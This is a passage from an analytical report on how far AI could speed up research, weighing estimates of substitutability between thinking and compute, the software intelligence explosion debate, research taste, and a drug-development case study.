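The sample is only five people, all from the interviewers' own contacts, and Forethought thinks they lean towards expecting fast progress. Their reasons are more useful than their estimates, because the reasons show what the estimates depend on.

### Epoch AI and Davidson on a software explosion

Epoch AI has used the manufacturing estimate to argue against a software intelligence explosion. It wrote that it knew of no good estimate of θ for AI research, but that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often hard to replace. If θ were −0.4 in AI research, as in manufacturing, a software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

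Tom Davidson replied in a research note for Forethought, calculating that a θ of −0.4 would limit software progress to about six times today's speed. He said he was unsure where Epoch AI's "less than an order of magnitude" came from. One way to reach that figure is to work out when progress would stop accelerating. With equal weights and θ at −0.4, once AI labour is ten times as plentiful, another 1% of labour adds less than 0.3% to research. Progress then keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are above about 3.5. Davidson estimated the returns at about 1.2 by 2025, although Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate was 4. On most estimates of the returns, Epoch AI's conclusion follows if θ is −0.4 and the supply of experiments is fixed.

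Davidson disputes both conditions. He notes that the estimates of θ mostly come from small changes in inputs over short periods, and that longer-run estimates tend to be higher. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because a factory with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first, but over time engineers invent methods that can. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. This is plausible if they only need to divide up tasks or rewrite code, but less plausible if finding the new methods takes many experiments.

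He also objects that economists measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. A software explosion would bring all three, and researchers in the survey behind *AI 2027* thought talent made a large difference. This is a fair criticism of the manufacturing estimate, but it may also mean that no single θ describes the problem, because a thousand extra coders would run into different limits than one person who is much better at choosing experiments.

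He also argues that a shortage of compute would stall progress only if it blocked every way of improving AI, whereas the CES function implies that progress stalls if either input does. AI companies can choose between several routes, such as better training methods, better data or better software around an existing model. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed gave the example of fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a finished model to a particular task. It uses little compute and depends more on talent.

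Davidson prefers a θ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply ceilings on the speedup that he finds implausibly low. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is too low, which rules out θ below −0.3, and he doubts a ceiling below 30. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of what unlimited thinking could do, such as designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every part of the software. This is weak evidence about θ, because he starts from a judgement about the largest possible speedup and works backwards. Someone who found a ceiling of 5 believable could use the same method to get −0.4.

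He is more cautious than the reply might suggest. He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, where "software explosion" means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

### Do experiments get cheaper as software improves?

Davidson's most important objection is that a company can run more experiments on the same number of chips as algorithms become more efficient. If an algorithm needs half as much computing for the same result, the company can run twice as many tests of models at that level.

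If better software reduced the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduced the compute needed to run AI researchers, the two inputs would grow together and θ would hardly matter. Doubling both inputs to a CES function doubles its output, whatever the value of θ. A fast software explosion would then be possible even if thinking could not replace any experiments.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raises the opposite possibility, that progress in software does little to reduce the compute that experiments need. That would happen if useful experiments had to stay close in size to the best models. Software that makes a test run twice as efficient also makes the largest training run twice as efficient, so a company that uses the gain to build a better model can run no more near-frontier tests with the same compute than before.

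Davidson gives two answers to the claim that near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck on AI software progress. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. Second, over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and he writes that it did not.

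The second answer is weaker than it looks, because the world's supply of chips matters less than how many chips the leading companies used. Those companies raised their research budgets along with their training budgets. A company that spends a hundred times as much on a model can also spend a hundred times as much on tests, so it can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. The number of researchers also grew, which could have hidden the effects of a shortage of experiments.

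Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that algorithms for the main phase of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year in models near the frontier but only 1.5-fold a year in small ones, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). This is some direct evidence for the near-frontier view, because improvements that show up mainly in large models are hard to find with small experiments. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they wanted to build large models. If chips were scarce, they might look for methods that work at small scale, as academic laboratories already do.

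### A check against the past

The CES function can also be checked against history. It treats compute and thinking alike, so if a shortage of compute limits the gain from more thinking, a shortage of thinking must also limit the gain from more compute. Between 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet started the current wave of AI, and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew roughly a hundred-million-fold, while AI researchers' labour grew perhaps a thousandfold.

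Suppose thinking and compute were in balance in 2012 and θ was −0.4. By 2025, thinking would have been so scarce relative to compute that doubling a company's compute would have sped up its research by less than 1%. Yet the companies were spending huge sums on chips at the time, and their researchers were asking for more.

Davidson accepted this objection as a further reason to put θ above −0.2 when the input is raw compute. The objection is much weaker when the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number grew far less. The historical record is therefore evidence against strong bottlenecks if the input is raw compute, but is consistent with them if the input is near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu found the same split in the price data.

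The ceiling also depends heavily on the starting point. A company with a single slow researcher and today's chips would have far more compute than it could use, and adding staff would speed it up enormously. The ceilings in this debate rest on the assumption that thinking and compute are about equally scarce now. Davidson defends this assumption on the grounds that AI companies pay very high salaries and also want more chips, so neither input can be close to worthless to them.

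### How much weight does compute deserve?

One can estimate the weight α, which Forethought sets at one half, from company budgets. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1% increase in an input raises research by 1% times that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that staff pay accounts for about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Ho and Whitfill (2025) likewise give compute a weight of about two thirds in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

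| θ | Ceiling if compute has half the weight | Ceiling if it has two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 58 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.5 |

With this weight, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range gives a ceiling below 10, which he considers implausible. So he would have to choose a θ closer to zero or argue that budgets are a poor guide. Budgets could be a poor guide because companies may buy chips for reasons other than research efficiency, and because the pay figure comes from a time when AI did little of the thinking.

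Ho and Whitfill calculate that even at θ = 0, where there is no ceiling, giving compute two thirds of the weight cuts the returns to extra thinking by about a factor of three, to below one. Software progress on a fixed stock of chips would then slow down instead of accelerating, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need. Forethought's report on a software explosion assumed θ = 0, so this result is a problem for its argument even under its own assumption.

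Computer chess provides the best data on returns in software research. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other. Epoch AI used the number of these experiments to measure research effort, and estimated that each doubling of effort increases the program's computing efficiency by 0.83 of a doubling, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just below the level needed for acceleration. However, the ideas behind the tests also changed over the years, so the estimate does not separate the contribution of thinking from that of testing.

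### The 2026 evidence

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* appeared in September 2026, fourteen months after the earlier estimate of θ, and is no more definite about the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call that estimate inconclusive and do not offer a new one. They ask instead how much more research gets done each time AI becomes a little more capable. This quantity already includes the effect of any bottlenecks that exist today.

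The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks. Making software ten times as efficient adds about 15 points to the index. Doubling research effort is estimated to roughly double software efficiency. For progress to keep accelerating without outside help, those 15 points must therefore make research about ten times as productive, which works out at 15% per point.

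Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI seemed to give little or no help, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, and the researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If Kwa's estimate of a 1.8-fold speedup for Anthropic's research as a whole is closer to the truth, the increase was under 4% per point.

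The gain per point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the company evidently found extra AI labour worth taking chips from other research. But even an accurate figure for today's gain cannot show how quickly the gain will fall as thinking becomes plentiful while experiments stay scarce, which is what θ is supposed to describe.

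METR tested what happens when developers spend more on AI researchers by having AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model that Trammell also proposed for such tests. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1%. The agents seem to have run out of good ideas, which better AI might fix. A shortage of experiments is a less obvious explanation, because the agents' budget covered chips for experiments as well as for thinking.

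Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey could help estimate α but would be of little use for estimating θ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up work by 41% if θ is 0, by 38% if it is −0.4 and by 33% if it is −1, and no manager could reliably tell these speedups apart. An experiment with AI labour could test much larger differences, because a company can give one team a hundred times as many AI researchers as another.

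### From chips to cell cultures

Evidence from AI research transfers poorly to wet laboratories, where scientists work with cells, chemicals and animals. Davidson's best argument does not apply there, because better AI software reduces the computing power needed for experiments on AI software but not the days a cell culture needs to grow. Physical experiments take less time or money only if somebody invents a better instrument or method, and testing that invention also requires physical experiments.

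Small experiments are also less informative in biology than in AI research. An AI researcher can train a series of models, each ten times larger than the last, and check how well the small ones predict the large ones. A biologist can move from cells to mice to people, but these differ in more than size, so results at one stage are a weaker guide to the next. Even a precise estimate of θ from AI research would therefore probably be too optimistic for drug development.

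A researcher interviewed by Forethought said that AI needs data from the physical world for robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, and that this data arrives very slowly compared with the speed of AI thinking. The researcher thought the best use of abundant AI thinking might be to design laboratories that return results quickly, and expected these laboratories to look quite different from ones built for people.

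Of the estimates above, only Ahmadpoor and Jones's covers laboratory science, and they varied the scientists, not the experiments. In the self-driving laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, a program chose the experiments and needed about one-sixth as many as random selection would have. This is closer to replacing experiments with thinking, but we can't estimate θ from it without knowing how much thinking went into the choices and how many more experiments a hundred times as much thinking would have saved.

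A regression like Whitfill and Wu's also could not estimate how well thinking could replace waiting in clinical research, because it infers how replaceable an input is from how buyers respond to its price. A hospital can buy more scanners or recruit more patients when they become cheaper, but it cannot buy a five-year survival result in one year, so the wait has no price.

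## Which assumptions give tenfold and which give hundredfold

The unaccelerated share, r, is the fraction of today's research that AI does not speed up. The largest r that still allows a tenfold or hundredfold overall speedup depends on whether money can buy more of the unaccelerated work. Most of the forecasters' treatments of experiments can be compared using r. The thresholds and speedups below were calculated for this report from the published formulas, except where a source is credited.

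| What limits the speedup | Quantity | Limit for tenfold | Limit for hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | r | at most 10% | at most 1% |
| Capacity that money can buy, θ = −1 | r | at most 32% | at most 10% |
| The same, with all machines infinitely productive | Human tasks that people keep, h | at most 47% | at most 15% |
| The same, with half of today's machine tasks unimproved | h | at most 22% | impossible |
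| Fixed compute with half the weight | θ | at least −0.30 | at least −0.15 |
| Fixed compute with two thirds of the weight | θ | at least −0.18 | at least −0.09 |

### Waiting time or capacity

If AI leaves only waiting time, the maximum gain is 1/r. If it leaves work that money can buy more of, Jones's formula gives 1/r² at θ = −1.

The square appears because money saved elsewhere can buy more experiments. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's human tasks for free and eliminates half of its non-labour spending. Non-labour spending is a third of research budgets, so r is one sixth. A project that used to take 60 weeks still needs ten weeks on the instruments that AI did not improve, which makes it 6 times as fast. If the laboratory also spends the five sixths of its budget that it saved on instruments, it can have six times as many. If they finish the remaining work six times as fast, the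 project takes 12 days, which is 36 times as fast as before. So even with every human task automated, the speedup is less than tenfold under the waiting rule and less than a hundredfold under both rules.

The example assumes that the remaining step takes a sixth of the time and a sixth of the money. If the two shares differ, the limit is one divided by their product. The share of money belongs in that product only if spending more on the step speeds it up.

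Even where more money helps, it takes time to have an effect. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* estimates that running ten times as many medical experiments in the United States, with ideas no better than today's, would require around 1.4 million people trained in at least the basic laboratory procedures. The country has about 146,000 medical scientists. Laboratories would also need new buildings, which typically take a year or two to put up. The 1/r² rule therefore describes a research system that has had several years to expand, while 1/r is more accurate for the first year or two.

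In Jones's model, a hundredfold speedup at θ = −1 requires machines to become 44 times as productive if people keep no tasks, and about 360 times as productive if people keep 10%. If people keep 15%, no finite improvement is enough.

In METR's simpler model of AI research, a laboratory can move people between tasks but can't turn savings into more chips. If AI takes over 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, and research speeds up by ten raised to the model's exponent for labour. If that exponent were one half and computing power didn't grow, the share of tasks left to people would have to fall to 1% for a tenfold speedup and to 0.01% for a hundredfold one.

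### How close θ has to be to zero

For AI research on a fixed number of chips, the thresholds for θ are 0.15 apart, while the published estimates Forethought collected span a range seven times as wide.

With equal weights, a θ of −0.4 sets the same ceiling as a project that spends 18% of its time waiting. The equivalent share is 3% for a θ of −0.2 and 0.1% for a θ of −0.1. The AI researchers Forethought interviewed expected AI progress to go 2 to 20 times as fast. If they were describing a ceiling, that would correspond to waiting for between 50% and 5% of the time.

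These thresholds assume unlimited cognitive labour. With equal weights and θ at exactly −0.15, a hundredfold speedup would take about 300 quadrillion times today's cognitive labour. At θ = −0.1, it would take 660,000 times. With the ten-million-fold increase in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, a hundredfold speedup requires θ above about −0.12. A tenfold speedup requires much less labour, 800 times today's level at θ = −0.2.

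The weight on compute can change the answer as much as θ. If compute has two thirds of the weight, even the most favourable published estimate of θ, −0.15, gives a ceiling of only 15. People inside AI companies disagree about how much compute matters. Inference Magazine quotes Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, as guessing that the company's Gemini programme would go five times as fast with ten times the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a Twitter poll with 185 responses, in which the median answer to a similar question was between 1.2 and 2.

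At θ = −0.2, a fivefold gain from ten times the compute implies a weight on compute of 0.75 and a ceiling of 4 on the speedup from more thinking alone. A twofold gain implies a weight of 0.35 and a ceiling of about 190. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that the poll's respondents do less compute-intensive work than researchers at the leading companies. If so, Douglas's guess of a fivefold gain is the better guide, and more thinking alone would not bring even a tenfold speedup at that θ.

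### Two treatments without a fixed ceiling

The tenfold penalty on effort in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* only delays progress, because effort soon grows enough to offset it.

Progress can still settle at a steady speed, because ideas get harder to find. In the idea production function, the long-run growth rate of technology is

λ × growth rate of effort / β

With λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and effort growing fivefold a year, technology eventually improves about 40 times as fast as it does today, with or without the tenfold penalty. The more detailed version in the paper's notes, which gives thinking an exponent of 0.7 and holds laboratories fixed, lowers the long-run speed to about 28 times today's. In the paper's aggressive case, where effort grows 25-fold a year, the two figures are 81 and 57. All four are between tenfold and a hundredfold. To sustain progress at a hundred times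 today's speed, effort would have to grow more than 50-fold every year, even if research needed no experiments.

Better research taste offers another way past the ceiling. If a shortage of compute limits a company to five times as many experiments, but each becomes twenty times as valuable, AI software improves a hundred times as fast. With a limit of two, experiments would have to become fifty times as valuable. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how such gains could multiply to 2,500:

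- choosing experiments ten times as well
- learning five times as much from each one
- avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them
- running each with a twenty-fifth of the compute

The post calls any one of these a remarkable achievement. The last would also be hard to copy in medicine, where a trial with a twenty-fifth of the patients would usually be too small to show whether a drug works.

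*TasteVal* (2026) provides some direct evidence on taste by comparing how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. It estimates that AI's experimental taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures Model imply about 8 points. At the faster rate, a twentyfold improvement would take 20 points instead of 35. For comparison, models gained 16 points over the period in which Cunningham and colleagues estimated AI's effect on productivity at Anthropic. The faster rate also raises the share of simulations that end in a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%.

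A doubling every 4.6 points is a gain of about 15% per point, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues calculated AI progress needs to keep accelerating. But this gain counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. If that share is two thirds, the effective gain is 10% per point, and the rest has to come from AI doing other research work.

Each task in *TasteVal* ran on a single chip and gave a fast, clear score. Experiments at the leading companies are much larger and run in parallel, and their results are often harder to interpret. The 88% figure also depends on the assumption that the parts of taste the test didn't measure improve just as quickly. I think it is good evidence that AI's taste is improving fast on small problems, but much weaker evidence for a twentyfold gain on large ones.

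### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Headline number | What speeds up | How experiments enter | Ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 100 to 1,000 years of progress in one year | Science | Not modelled; he names computing power and institutions as limits | None stated |
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years | Biology and medicine | Waiting time that new methods can shorten | A minimum delay for each result |
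| Jones | Tenfold if people keep less than 47% of their tasks | Progress per research dollar | Tasks that AI leaves undone | Yes, 1/r² at θ = −1 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 5, rising to 2,000 | AI software | Fixed compute, offset by better choice of experiments | None given |
| AI Futures Project | 2 to 201 from unlimited coding | AI software | Experiment compute, with taste as a multiplier | Yes, but better taste raises it |
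| Forethought | At most 32 if θ is −0.2 | AI software | Fixed compute | Yes, if θ is below zero |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of progress in a decade | Technology overall | Ten times more thinking needed | No fixed one |
| Trammell | None | Research of any kind | A cap on how much effort can work in parallel | Yes at any moment, but technology raises it |
| Epoch AI's *GATE* | Growth above 20% a year | World output | Only within spending on AI research | Yes, while people still do some tasks |
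| Jones and Tonetti | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075, or nearly 10% by 2040 | Economic output | Ordinary output that laboratories buy | Yes, if some tasks always need people |
| Inference Magazine | 3 to 9% a year of extra growth | Economic output | Laboratory capacity and regulatory approval | None stated |

The largest multipliers apply only to AI software, except for Altman's forecast of a hundredfold or more for science in general. The forecasts for medicine and for technology overall are around tenfold.

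The economic models' figures aren't comparable with the tenfold and hundredfold forecasts. Epoch AI reports that in *GATE*, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its current level. None of that money pays for research outside AI, so the model's growth rates can't support or contradict a forecast about medicine.

### Which assumptions move the answer most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, over a range that appears in the literature, and holds the others fixed.

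| Assumption | Range | Speedup at each end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much better research taste can get, if throughput can rise fivefold | From no better to 1,000 times better | 5 and 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of research that AI leaves untouched, at θ = −1 | From 5/6 to 1/15 | 1.44 and 225 | 156 |
| θ, with fixed compute and equal weights | From −1.2 to −0.15 | 1.8 and 102 | 57 |
| Weight on compute, at θ = −0.2 | From 0.75 to 0.35 | 4.3 and 188 | 43 |
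| How fast and slow fields combine, for speedups of 100 and 2 | Harmonic or arithmetic mean | 3.9 and 51 | 13 |
| Whether savings can buy more experiments, at r = 1/6 | No or yes | 6 and 36 | 6 |
| Amount of thinking, at θ = −0.2 | From 100 to 1,000,000 times | 6 and 24 | 4 |

Taste ranks first in the table mainly because nobody knows its limit. The thousandfold figure is Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgement of how far AI could exceed the best humans. In the AI Futures Model, the best human researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If AI could only match that researcher, taste would drop to the bottom of the table.

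For physical science, I think the most important assumption is the share of research that AI leaves untouched, because waiting limits the speedup whatever θ is. Tadepalli finds a similar pattern in AI research, where growth slows if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research by less than it speeds up the work of researchers, because labour is only one input to research.

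The amount of thinking matters least, even though forecasts of it differ enormously. In a CES function with equal weights and θ at −0.2, the ten-million-fold increase in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case gives a speedup of 26, and the hundred-trillion-fold increase in their aggressive case gives 32. The two speedups differ greatly only if θ is very close to zero.

### One drug programme under three treatments

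*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US government, gives average stage lengths for new drugs. Companies often start one phase of trials before the previous one ends, so the time until the next stage starts is shorter than the stage itself. The second column uses the study's method for estimating that overlap.

| Stage | Average length | Time until the next stage starts |
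|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical work, from finding a target to animal tests | 31.2 months | 31.2 months |
| Phase 1 trials | 27.8 months | 16.6 months |
| Phase 2 trials | 34.0 months | 27.2 months |
| Phase 3 trials | 38.0 months | 25.9 months |
| Regulatory review | 16.2 months | 16.2 months |

The whole programme takes 117 months, or nearly ten years. Of that, 7.2 years run from the first human trial to approval, though other sources suggest this part often takes longer. *Accelerating Drug Development*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues, gives a median of about 8 years for drugs approved in 2020–2024, and a handbook from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, gives an average of 10.5 years.

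Suppose AI reduces the non-clinical work to nothing, a generous assumption because that stage includes animal tests. The three treatments then differ in what happens to the remaining work.

| Treatment | Trials | Review | Total | Speedup of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with 31 months of non-clinical work | 70 months | 16 months | 117 months | 1 |
| Trials as waiting time | 70 months | 16 months | 86 months | 1.4 |
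| Trials as capacity that money can buy | 42 months | 16 months | 58 months | 2.0 |
| Trials as a constraint that loosens | 29 months | 5 months | 34 months | 3.4 |

The second treatment uses Sertkaya and Berger's estimate that non-clinical work accounts for 40% of the cost of an approved drug, after counting failed candidates and the cost of tying up money for years. If that work were free, a company could spend about 1.7 times as much on everything else. The table assumes that trials would then go 1.7 times as fast, which is probably too optimistic. With more money, a company can open more hospitals to a trial and fill it sooner, but doctors still have to follow the patients for as long as before. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, lists slow enrolment, gaps between trials and the length of the trials themselves among the causes of delay. Money and better planning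 can reduce the first two much more easily than the third.

For the third treatment, the table uses the fastest programme Smith and colleagues describe, Amgen's lung cancer drug Lumakras, which took about 2.8 years from its first human trial to approval in 2021. Amgen extended the first trial directly into the next phase and measured whether tumours shrank, without waiting to see how long patients lived. The US regulator accepted that evidence after a review of about five months, though Amgen still had to run a confirmatory trial after approval. The company knew exactly which mutation to target, and many patients had no good alternative. AI might create such conditions more often, but Smith and colleagues warn that very few programmes take less than five years.

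Amodei's estimate of one year from start to finish would make the programme 9.8 times as fast. For his tenfold forecast for medicine to hold, almost every drug would therefore have to move about three times as fast as Lumakras did. Inference Magazine doubts that even excellent drugs move so quickly. Its examples are the weight-loss drug semaglutide, which reached wide use more than a decade after the first patents in 2008, and the malaria vaccine, which spent 23 years in trials. A hundredfold speedup would cut the entire programme to five weeks.

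The number of new drugs could increase by a larger factor than the speed at which each one is developed. On Sertkaya and Berger's figures, only about one in eight drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so AI could help by predicting which ones will succeed. The gain is smaller than eightfold because most failures happen before the large Phase 3 trials. Each approved drug now requires about 5,300 trial patients, including those who tested drugs that failed. If no drug failed, each would require about 2,100, so the same number of patients would yield 2.5 times as many drugs.

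Ten times as many drug approvals with the same total number of trial patients would mean 530 patients per approval, which is possible only if the drugs work so well that small trials can prove their effect. A hundred times as many would leave 53 patients for all of a drug's trials, about as many as a single Phase 1 trial enrols today.
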